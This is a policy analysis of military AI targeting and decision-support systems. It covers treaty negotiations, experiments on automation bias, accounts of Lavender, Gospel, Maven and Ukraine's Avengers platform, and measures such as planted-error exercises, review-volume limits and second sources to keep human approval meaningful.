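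An army could get around a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people by giving an officer a button and ten seconds to press it each time the software chose a person to attack. The weapon would no longer act without human intervention, but the software would choose the same people as before. The ban's protection would then depend on what the officer could learn about each person in ten seconds.

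Negotiators have reasons to keep the scope narrow. A treaty on everything that informs a strike might cover maps and weather forecasts, and it would reopen an agreement that took the experts three years. A wider scope would also give reluctant governments more to object to. India already insists that any rules must not stigmatise emerging technologies or impede legitimate research.

Proposals covering decision support have therefore advanced elsewhere. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, for a resolution on military AI as a whole. The resolution set up informal exchanges in Geneva, where states could discuss targeting software, but did not start negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

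On the same day, the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The demand could cover software that interprets missile warnings, which the Senate committee's ban on AI launch decisions does not. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine nuclear-armed states would have to carry out the demand, and six of them voted against it.

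The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, also used broader language than the Geneva mandate when she told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). Targeting software is a technology of war even if lawyers do not class it as a weapon.

Negotiators could apply that principle by regulating the decision to attack, whatever equipment a unit uses. For example, they could forbid attacks on targets proposed by software until a person had checked each target against separate evidence, much as the House bill on human authority would require of American commanders. The same rule would then cover the camp's ranking program and the gun with a ten-second button. However, the existing convention is about weapons, so opponents could argue that a rule on decisions belongs in another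 forum.

### Existing law, verification and consensus

Russia told the September meeting that international humanitarian law already applies in full and that it saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions. It wants each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States took a related position, asking the experts to spend more time explaining how existing rules apply.

International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can predict may largely restate it. But no general rule stops a machine from selecting an enemy soldier if it can tell soldiers from civilians. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would add that rule, and the argument for it is largely ethical. The ICRC objects to delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. The argument for agreed wording is also practical, because governments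 already use several different standards for human involvement, and Austria warned that a multitude of national interpretations could undermine the law.

Russia also claims that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. The ICRC replies that recent high-technology wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation", not better outcomes for civilians. This evidence is a fair warning against manufacturers' promises, but it does not separate the effect of the technology from commanders' choices about how to use it.

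Verification is the harder problem. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a weapon's autonomy may be a software setting. A drone could wait for human approval during an inspection, then attack without it after a software update. Investigators may also be unable to tell from wreckage whether a person approved an attack, as at Zaporizhzhia.

Supporters can point out that the ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors either. States apply such treaties through their own weapons reviews, training and courts, and companies have less reason to develop a product they cannot legally sell. At the September meeting the United States suggested voluntary exchanges about national practice, which could build some confidence. None of this fully answers the objection, because the case for a treaty starts from the fear that a rival will cheat. In the example of the two drone armies, both sides would still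 have a reason to break a promise that neither could check.

The consensus rule lets any reluctant state stop or delay the work. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking negotiations in 2021. In 2024 the parties had to hold their annual meeting informally after Russia demanded limits on observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

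Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties, if at least eighteen agree, call a conference on a new protocol. No single state could then block the start of talks, though states might still insist on consensus to adopt the result. Willing states could also write a treaty outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa wants to negotiate binding rules but cautioned against leaving the convention because it brings together states with different security interests. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would not affect the rivalry among them.

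The mine treaty provides evidence both for and against binding rules. It influenced at least one country that never joined, the United States, which for several years limited its use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula. But in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia, so rivalry can also lead states to abandon binding rules. Each of the five had to win a parliamentary vote, give formal notice and wait six months, whereas Hegseth changed American policy on military AI with a memorandum.

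## Do people keep real authority over AI recommendations?

Neither the draft treaty text nor Directive 3000.09 covers separate software that only recommends targets. This gap matters less if the person who approves the strike can recognise a bad recommendation and refuse it. Otherwise, the software in effect chooses the targets.

One view is that software proposes targets faster than people can examine them, so tired staff accept nearly everything and approval has become a formality. An opinion article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief asks at what point human validation becomes "a fiction".

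The opposing view is that trained people still decide. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote on 11 March 2026 during the war with Iran. In the same statement, quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), he added that AI can turn work that took hours or days into seconds. Some researchers also doubt that people defer to machines as readily as critics suppose. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without testing it, that people rubber-stamp AI recommendations.

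### How much a reviewer can check

Suppose, for illustration, that ten reviewers each work an eight-hour shift without a break. Together they have 80 hours, or 288,000 seconds, of review time a day. Suppose 10 per cent of the software's recommendations are wrong and the reviewers catch 30 per cent of the wrong ones.

| Recommendations a day | Time for each | Wrong | Caught | Wrong but approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
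| 1,000 | 4.8 minutes | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 14,400 | 20 seconds | 1,440 | 432 | 1,008 |

The second row is generous, because it assumes that reviewers catch as large a share of errors in 20 seconds as in 4.8 minutes.

Review still lowers the error rate in this example. If the reviewers of 1,000 recommendations approve every correct one, they approve 970 in all, and about 7 per cent of those are wrong, compared with 10 per cent without review. But an official could truthfully say that a person had approved every strike in either row, and nobody could learn about the 70 or the 1,008 from that statement.

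The outcome depends heavily on how many errors reviewers catch. If they caught 90 of the 100, only ten would get through. Nobody outside the armed forces knows what share a real targeting team catches, but in several experiments researchers have given people wrong advice and counted how often they followed it.

### Experiments on following and refusing advice

Automation bias leads people to accept too much of a machine's advice. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject that advice and rely on one's own judgement, even when the evidence favours the machine.

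In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

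After a participant answered, a supposed team member offered an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Some rounds had no advice and served as a control.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the likelihood of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every one right.

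These differences are modest, and changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often right. The study is therefore better evidence of who follows an algorithm's advice than of how often following it does harm.

For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. These estimates adjust for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

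The cadets therefore did far better than the reviewers in the illustration, though the comparison slightly overstates how well they did. The 8.3 per cent counts cadets who gave up a right answer for a wrong one. It leaves out those who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm and saw no reason to change, and they would also fail to catch a wrong target.

Training may explain the gap between the cadets and the public, but the study cannot show that it does. The cadets volunteered, and the two surveys took place three years apart, during which chatbots became popular. A person's AI background did not predict mistakes once the analysis controlled for West Point attendance. The cadets were also not serving officers and had not reviewed targets in a war.

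Kahn and her colleagues also report high algorithm aversion, with cadets refusing right advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures look inflated. The paper describes including only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant, but its count of 516 cadet rounds is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which would be about 524 (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions). If the count includes rounds in which the algorithm confirmed a right answer, many of the participants counted as averse had no contrary advice to refuse.

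*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study of Israeli military personnel by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, came closer to real targeting by using a replica of a decision-support system from actual operations. Its two experiments involved 2,015 people, according to the abstract reproduced in Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

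The result is strong evidence against the claim that soldiers simply trust the machine more than people, but it does not show that they approve the right strikes. An officer could be warier of the software than of a colleague and still accept too many bad targets from both. A reader commented beneath Schneier's post that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, a unit's mood could affect its review as much as the software's design does.

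In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested whether AI labels affect decisions to shoot. They ran two rounds in 2024, with 54 and 27 trainee officers. Each trainee watched 12 video clips as the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon, under orders to fire only on seeing hostile intent. Software labelled what the person on screen was holding, and the label was right, wrong or missing. The labelling made no significant difference to the trainees' decisions, even in the second round, when the researchers darkened and blurred the footage. With so few participants, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

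The trainees' own visual judgement was not a dependable safeguard either. In one series of clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when a figure in military clothing took out a rifle, but only 32 per cent when the figure took out an oddly shaped camera. Both estimates are for decisions made with a wrong label, but correct labels did not significantly improve decisions. The trainees remained highly confident even when they were wrong.

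*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions. The officers said they trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, left people some control and came under international oversight. These answers suggest that officers do not accept AI indiscriminately, but the survey did not show how they would use it, and they might be less discerning on a night shift with a long list of targets.

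### What a laboratory task can show about war

Independent judgement was probably easier in the aircraft experiments than it is in a targeting team, because participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice. A reviewer of machine-generated targets usually sees the recommendation first, and has to work out alone what they would have thought without it.

The advice was also wrong far more often than a useful military system would be. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. People using a system that is right nine times in ten may therefore become less watchful in a way that a ten-round experiment cannot reproduce. A reviewer may have stopped expecting mistakes by the four-hundredth recommendation of a shift.

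The aircraft task could not measure errors in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In targeting, the reviewer may never learn that the software did not account for a family living in the targeted building or failed to suggest a less harmful target.

In the aircraft and Australian experiments, the advice was only an identification, without reasons. A language model such as Claude can also give a fluent paragraph of reasons, which might expose a weak recommendation or make it more persuasive. These experiments cannot show which is more likely.

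In real units, reviewers also have commanders who want results and comrades in danger, and people die if the decision is wrong. These pressures could make reviewers more careful or less. The experiments can show that deference is not automatic and that some groups resist bad advice better than others, but they cannot measure how often reviewers in a unit at war would catch bad advice.

### Air defence before modern AI

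The best-documented failures involve older automated systems. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Horowitz and Kahn, failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friend from foe contributed to both accidents. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units routinely defaulted to the automated settings, which made it easier for that error to lead to an attack.

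The opposite mistake killed many more people in 1988, when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, who had full authority to overrule the system, rejected this under extreme stress and relied on their own wrong judgement.

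Both cases concern air defence, where crews may have only minutes to act and believe they are under attack. Most target recommendations allow more time, so the accidents are weak evidence of how often review fails elsewhere. But they do show that people can err in either direction when they poorly understand what is happening.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel has used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. Accounts conflict over how they worked and how carefully people checked their output.

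In April 2024, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers alleged to the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also alleged that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and that reviewers often spent only about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike. The error rate and the shorter review time in the illustration above come from these allegations.

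The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in JUSTICE, the magazine of an association of Jewish lawyers, gives the general Israeli principle that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. A 20-second review is compatible with this principle, which doesn't specify how carefully the decision must be made.

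Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions in seconds were "likely incorrect". In a footnote that relies on a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the use of Lavender to the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, the people who set the confidence threshold matter more and the individual reviewer matters less, because commanders who accept weak evidence will approve wrong targets however long each review takes.

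Tal Mimran, a legal expert who took part in Israeli deliberations over targets, gives a more reassuring account of Gospel. He told SIGNAL Media that once the system had located a target, a team of experts weighed the intelligence, the risks, the military benefit and the legality of an attack, and that commanders could disregard the recommendation. Mimran has first-hand knowledge of the process, but he may be inclined to defend it because he took part in it. His account may be compatible with the allegations about Lavender. Gospel reportedly proposed buildings and Lavender proposed people, so the army could have reviewed their recommendations differently.

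Records like those the Senate committee's draft would require of American forces could resolve much of this dispute. Without them, outsiders must weigh the accounts of anonymous insiders against those of an institution defending its own conduct. Six similar accounts deserve attention, but they cannot establish how common the practice was.

### Maven and Claude in the war with Iran

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines data from many sources and uses AI to help staff find and rank targets. According to an opinion article in War on the Rocks, the system ran Claude during the 2026 war with Iran and helped to generate and prioritise targets. The Pentagon was still phasing Claude out at the time, after its break with Anthropic.

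Maven clearly speeds up the work. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that it brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Before the war, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used it with 20 people and performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. This saves a great deal of labor, but it also means that each person now oversees work once shared among about 100 people.

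The War on the Rocks article calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours, a widely cited figure for the war, leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. This calculation assumes that one person makes every decision in turn and that nobody examined any target before that day. Twenty teams working at once would have almost 29 minutes for each strike, and planners may have studied many of the sites for years. The 86-second figure is a good reason to ask how the reviews worked, but it doesn't show that they were hurried.

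The worst reported error of the war has no proven link to AI. An article from Georgia Tech (2026) cites evidence suggesting that a Tomahawk missile struck a girls' school next to an Iranian naval base, killing about 175 people, most of them students. It raises a US intelligence failure as a possible cause. In 1999, long before language models, intelligence mistakes led American bombers to hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. If a database wrongly lists a school as part of a base, a reviewer who checks a recommendation against the same database won't find the error.

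Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decisions may well be accurate, but it doesn't establish what those people could examine or how often they rejected the AI's recommendations.

### Ukraine

The Cipher Brief reports that Ukraine's Avengers platform analyses drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. People validate the targets and allocate munitions, and the platform does not fire weapons. Ukrainian officials say it filters information for people to judge and does not replace their judgement.

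At that peak, the ten reviewers in the illustration would together receive about 1,700 recommendations a day and have 2.8 minutes for each. The actual time depends on how many people Ukraine assigns to the task, and its front-line units have few to spare because they are at 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. But a tank or gun in drone footage is easier to verify by eye than the claim that a particular man belongs to an armed group. Because munitions are scarce, someone must also choose among the targets, and may reject a bad recommendation at that stage.

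The Cipher Brief concludes that the war provides empirical evidence that human oversight is eroding. Its evidence is mostly about the volume of targets, the speed of attacks and the shortage of soldiers. These make erosion likely, but they do not show how many wrong recommendations people approved.

Ukraine has dropped individual approval for one task, which is intercepting incoming Russian drones. Its Octopus interceptor drone can detect and destroy them without a person approving each interception. People could die while operators wait for approvals in a mass attack, and the target usually has nobody on board. Dropping approval is also more candid than asking an operator to approve hundreds of interceptions that they cannot assess.

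### Why review fails

The experiments are evidence against the claim that people always defer to AI, but the deployed systems show that formal approval is weak evidence of real authority. Human review can fail because people have too little time, lack independent evidence, feel pressure to agree or cannot follow the system's reasoning. These causes need different remedies, and the evidence for them is uneven.

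Of the reasons people defer to AI, **a lack of independent evidence** has the broadest support. The cadets resisted most wrong advice in rounds where they could check the aircraft for themselves. In the nine-country study, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often when the aircraft was harder to see. The Australian trainees were also more likely to report that labels had influenced them when the footage was blurred, though their decisions did not change significantly. With Patriot, the tracking and the identification of friendly aircraft both failed, so operators could not use one to catch the other's error.

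Even so, no experiment described here changed only the available evidence. Good evidence is also not always enough. The War on the Rocks article on Iran describes a mistaken American strike in Kabul in 2021, after which a review had to reconstruct what the analysts had seen and what they had assumed.

**Reviewers may have too little time to check a recommendation.** Nobody can open the footage, check a map and consult another source in 20 seconds. The effect of smaller differences, such as two minutes instead of five, is much less certain. The harder aircraft rounds combined time pressure with hidden features, so their results can't show how much of the effect came from time pressure. Extra time also helps little when a reviewer can see only the software's score.

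People need time to judge whether a recommended strike is wise, as well as to check for errors. British doctrine separates the legal adviser's question, whether a strike could comply with international law, from the policy adviser's question, whether to strike at all. An enemy commander might be a lawful target and also be exploring a ceasefire through a secret channel. Deciding whether killing him is worth ending the talks takes much longer than the minute it may take to confirm his identity.

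A large number of correct recommendations can also weaken human authority. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year with an AI system that finds fifty in a day. The law permits attacks on such targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every target. Reviewers who check targets one at a time might make no mistakes and still never consider whether the total destruction makes sense. He presents this as a theoretical argument and accepts that armies might seek equally widespread destruction without AI.

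The case that staff are under pressure to agree with AI recommendations rests mainly on informed argument. Patriot provides one documented example, since the units' normal practice favoured the automated settings. An earlier article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and how staff are evaluated determine whether they treat judgement as an obligation or as "friction to be minimized". An analyst whose superior counts approved targets has a reason not to delay approvals.

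The experiments on individuals could not test pressure to agree, because participants had no superior waiting for an answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that an organization whose procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants could cause harm even if no operator had automation bias. They suggest studying the problem with teams. Until someone does, this pressure may be the most underestimated of the four causes.

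**Opaque reasoning.** In the Israeli study, participants with less information were less willing to act on the system's advice, contrary to the usual fear that people obey what they do not understand. When given more detail, they approved it about as often as they approved human intelligence. A 2023 study from National Intelligence University found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI agent gave more explainable recommendations, although self-described experts engaged with the more sophisticated algorithms only reluctantly.

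When people can't see how an AI reached its recommendation, they can reject good advice as well as accept bad advice. But research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that explanations can encourage misplaced trust if they are oversimplified or mentally demanding. A more persuasive explanation helps only if the recommendation is right.

Opacity may do the most damage after a mistaken strike. Investigators in the Kabul review could question analysts about their assumptions and suggest changes. If software nominates a target for reasons nobody can reconstruct, investigators may establish who approved the strike without learning why the target was on the list, and the next reviewer will face the same error.

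## How human authority over decision support can be maintained

Before an officer reviews a recommendation, other people have decided how many will arrive in a shift, what footage will appear beside each one, and whether the officer has other sources to check. If they chose badly, telling the officer to be careful will achieve little. Researchers who want to strengthen review therefore study a system's whole life cycle, from the first decision about its purpose to its retirement.

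Bode (2026), a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, warned a UN meeting in June about *nominal human control*, in which people appear to perform legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so. To prevent this, she wants rules to protect *human agency*. The AutoPractices project, which she led, defines human agency as the ability to understand and reasonably foresee what a system will do in a given setting, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used.

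The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) sorts the advice of 49 military, legal, technical and other experts into nine stages of a system's life. Most of their answers concerned the early stages, long before anyone approves a target. Armed forces already apply many of the recommended practices to other equipment. The project gathered expert judgement and did not measure whether the practices reduce mistakes. In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues see the move from broad principles to practical terms as a decisive phase in governing military AI.

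### Deciding what the person is there to do

Jovana Davidovic, a senior researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argues that most proposals rely on vague calls for "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment". According to PRIO's *What kinds of human involvement are necessary* (2025), she thinks a policy must state why it involves people, what kind of involvement it seeks and what exactly it governs.

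The officer at the guarded camp needs different things depending on why the officer is there. An officer whose job is to catch misidentified vehicles needs good footage and a guard with binoculars. An officer who must judge whether opening fire is wise during ceasefire talks needs political information and permission to wait, and better footage won't help. An army might also want the officer there only so that someone is responsible, but a signature could achieve that, so responsibility is a poor purpose on its own. Researchers use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not really control.

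An officer's approval is a weak safeguard if the officer has no definite task. A written purpose defines that task, so an inspector can check whether the officer did it. But a minister who reserves a judgement for people gives up the savings from automating it, and critics can later quote the commitment against the minister. The case for a written purpose rests more on logic than on measurement, because nobody can test whether a reviewer is effective without first specifying what the reviewer is meant to do.

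Humans should probably continue to judge whether a particular man belongs to an armed group, how much civilian harm a strike would justify and whether to strike at all. Software can sort hours of video without making these decisions. The AutoPractices experts also want officials to ask, before development starts, whether AI suits the task and whether routine use would erode skills the force needs.

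### What British policy requires

Britain has made some of this binding internal policy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) applies to all ministry staff and covers a system from concept to disposal. Unlike the American Directive 3000.09, it expressly includes decision-support tools, such as software that develops courses of action, so it would cover the camp's separate ranking program.

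For each agreed context of use, the responsible team must state where people are involved and who is ultimately accountable. If the context changes, the team must review both, which gives some protection against function creep. It must also analyse which functions belong to people and which to software, and show that this division leaves no gap in accountability. Operators must understand the operating context, and the system's behaviour must be bounded by limits on area, time or function.

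Riskier uses of AI need approval from more senior people, sometimes ministers. AI that contributes to the use of force receives special attention. Each year, the heads of the ministry's main organisations must send one of its top officials a statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence an auditor could check.

The wording is weaker on some of the points that matter most for decision support. The policy says that staff "should", rather than "must", identify alternative sources of information when AI gives an operator "advice". It uses "should" again for having an expert carry out additional checks on output that supports important or risky decisions. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may tailor it after assessing the risk. The policy says its reviews provide assurance to ministers "and thereby to Parliament", but it gives Parliament no right to see them. The 2024 text left the detailed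 framework for rating ethical risk to a second part.

### The Dstl method

British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" but does not specify how to tell whether a system provides it. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) describe a method for doing so, which they stress is not ministry policy. The method starts from six dimensions of human control that a NATO research team developed. Each is a matter of degree. A project team studies the task, the surroundings and the threat, then writes a requirement for each dimension that includes a measurable amount. Testers then check whether the system meets the requirements, usually by watching trained users in a live or simulated setting.

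The table applies the method to the camp. The requirements and their figures are invented for illustration.

| Dimension | Possible requirement for the camp's ranking program |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The officer can select any tracked vehicle, or none, and not only the top-ranked one |
| Ability to affect the system | The officer can limit alerts to a chosen area and time |
| Time | In 95 per cent of trials, at least three minutes remain between the alert and the last moment to decide |
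| Understanding of the situation | In nine trials out of ten, the officer correctly reports who else is near the vehicle |
| Understanding of the system | The officer can say which sensor produced an alert and how old its data are |
| Ability to predict behaviour | In eight trials out of ten, the officer correctly predicts whether fog or dust will mislead the program |

The main advantage of these requirements over the word "meaningful" is that a system can fail them. When an attack is too fast for anyone to intervene, the requirement for time can apply to the earlier decision, when commanders set the area, duration and permitted targets.

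The method doesn't establish whether three minutes is enough time, or whether nine correct reports in ten is good enough when the incorrect one could be about a family. Boardman and McNeish accept that specific methods still need significant work. They also warn that people may control each system separately but lose control of the combination. For example, an officer who has three minutes for one program's alert may have 40 seconds when four programs send alerts at once.

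### Design and purchase

Good design mainly helps users see how the software reached its output. The AutoPractices Project recommends that screens show the data points that led the software to select a target, offer several courses of action and make malfunctions visible. It also warns against priming and nudging users, for example with a display that makes one option look obviously right. Designers should involve users early to judge how much detail to show, because too much can overwhelm a tired analyst and too little can be misleading.

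A unit can also hide the software's score until the reviewer has looked at the evidence and recorded a view. The aircraft experiments used this order, but it takes longer, so a unit might use it for a random tenth of cases and compare the results.

The evidence for such design choices is limited. The Israeli experiments showed that extra detail changes decisions, but not that it improves them.

Purchase terms determine whether a force can correct a poor design later. The UK Ministry of Defence advises its teams to consider access to data, algorithms and models when they write contracts. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) quotes an expert who would also let users demand changes at no extra cost if "concept drift" reduces human control. Concept drift occurs when patterns the model learned no longer hold because the world has changed, for example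 when an enemy starts moving troops in civilian vans. Suppliers will charge for such a promise, and some may refuse it. Forces that buy finished commercial products also have fewer opportunities to involve their own staff in the design.

### Testing the people together with the software

A program that performs well alone can still do badly with a person in charge of it. Guards using a program to detect vehicles, for example, may ignore its correct alarms or stop looking for the vehicles it misses. The AutoPractices Project therefore wants independent testers to examine how well users understand the system, and to be free to recommend against deploying it. When AI replaces or assists an existing method, the UK Ministry of Defence requires its developers to consider the performance targets that already apply to that method, which are a useful benchmark. If the uncertainty left after testing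 is too great, the ministry must not adopt the AI.

Organisers can measure how well people review recommendations by planting errors in an exercise. Suppose the exercise contains 500 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and the reviewers do not know which.

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Correct recommendations | 45 | 405 | 450 |

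The reviewers rejected 35 of the 50 wrong recommendations, a catch rate of 70 per cent. With only 50 planted errors, luck could have moved that figure noticeably. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range for the underlying rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.7, n is 50 and z is 1.96, the value for 95 per cent confidence. These values give a range of about 56 to 81 per cent. If organisers repeated the exercise many times, about 95 per cent of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true catch rate.

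The bottom row matters too, because a team that rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate. This team rejected 10 per cent of the correct recommendations. In a real attack on the camp, some of those could have been about vehicles the guards needed to stop.

A commander may conclude that, under conditions like those of the exercise, the team probably catches more than half of such errors and misses at least about a fifth. The commander can then reject a claim that human approval removes nearly all mistakes, and has grounds to slow down or add reviewers.

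In the exercise, 15 of the 420 approved recommendations were wrong, or under 4 per cent. The commander therefore cannot conclude that 30 per cent of approved strikes are wrong because 30 per cent of wrong recommendations were missed. The share in an operation depends on how often the software errs, which the exercise did not measure. If the catch rate stays at 70 per cent, 6 wrong recommendations get through when 20 of every 1,000 are wrong, and 30 get through when 100 are.

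The catch rate may not carry over to war either. Organisers can plant only errors they have thought of and know to be errors. If every database lists a school as part of a naval base, the organisers may make the same mistake as the reviewers. People are also likely to be more alert when they know they are being tested. In laboratory experiments on visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a team tested with one wrong recommendation in ten may miss a larger share of errors in war if only one in a hundred is wrong.

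The calculation also treats the 50 decisions as independent. If two careless reviewers made most of the mistakes, the exercise provides less information than 50 independent decisions would. If it provides only as much as 25 would, the range widens to about 50 to 84 per cent.

Small exercises are poor at detecting improvement. If the team retrains and then catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its detection rate has risen from 70 to 80 per cent, but chance alone could easily produce that change. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of that size, organisers would need roughly 290 planted errors before the training and another 290 after it.

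Airport security services use a similar technique. Their software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and records whether the screener notices. A targeting unit would have to separate the exercise from real operations much more strictly, because a planted target that reached a gun crew could get people killed. Rehearsals on a separate network are safer, but analysts would still have to spend many hours producing believable errors, and the results would be valuable to an enemy.

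### Training and limits on daily volume

Training addresses people's tendency to believe the software too readily or to ignore it when it is right. Under British policy, it is essential that users practise a wide variety of scenarios, including unusual ones in which the software fails and they must use other methods. The AutoPractices Project also proposes regular practice in cross-checking outputs, and training for senior decision-makers as well as operators.

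The West Point study could not show whether training reduces mistakes. If some units received the training several months before others, organisers could find out by running the planted-error exercise with both groups before the second group is trained.

Training takes people away from their work, and frequent updates make that training outdated. If the Pentagon delivers new commercial models to users within 30 days of release, as Hegseth has ordered, an analyst may have learned the weaknesses of a model that has since been replaced. Commanders could delay an update to targeting software until users had retrained, but those users would then work with the older model for longer.

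Limiting the number of recommendations per day gives reviewers enough time to check each one, which training cannot do. Suppose a proper check takes ten minutes and ten reviewers can each concentrate for six hours a day. Together they can check 360 recommendations a day, or 180 if two people must examine each one separately. A commander who wants more must add reviewers rather than shorten the checks.

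Experts in the AutoPractices project favoured restrictions on speed, with an exception for emergencies such as fast-moving incoming threats. That exception needs a narrow definition, because almost any target can look urgent to the unit that wants to attack it. The experts also suggested "tactical patience", which means deliberately slowing the tempo, and having several operators review a decision.

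The case for limiting how many proposed targets people review rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. One drawback of a limit is that if software proposes 1,000 targets and people review the top 360, the software's ranking determines which 640 nobody sees. Reviewers could examine a small random sample of the rest to find out what the ranking misses. The military disadvantage is that some lawful and important targets will wait, and some will escape. But a limit also requires commanders to choose among lawful targets, which they do not have to do when they can approve them all.

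### Other evidence and recorded reasons

Lack of independent evidence had the broadest support among the explanations for deference, so giving users access to other sources is probably the most promising measure. Bode recommends that users be able to compare AI outputs with other data and intelligence, partly because doing so keeps their skills from fading.

The second source has to be one that could contradict the first, such as a recent photograph, an observer's report or an intercepted message. The unit could record in advance which sources count as separate for each type of target.

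A drone sent to a target to provide a second source cannot look for other targets, and an observer may have to take risks to get close. Sometimes no second source exists. A commander could then refer the decision to a superior or decline to strike, but needs a rule for such cases before coming under pressure. The cadets' results support the measure but do not show how well it would work in a targeting team.

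Requiring analysts to record a short reason whether they approve or refuse a target can reduce the pressure to agree with the system. The reason could be "launcher visible in both images" or "two adults and a child entered at 14:10". If analysts must explain a refusal but can approve with one click, approval is the easier choice on a long shift. Superiors should also avoid judging analysts by how many targets they approve.

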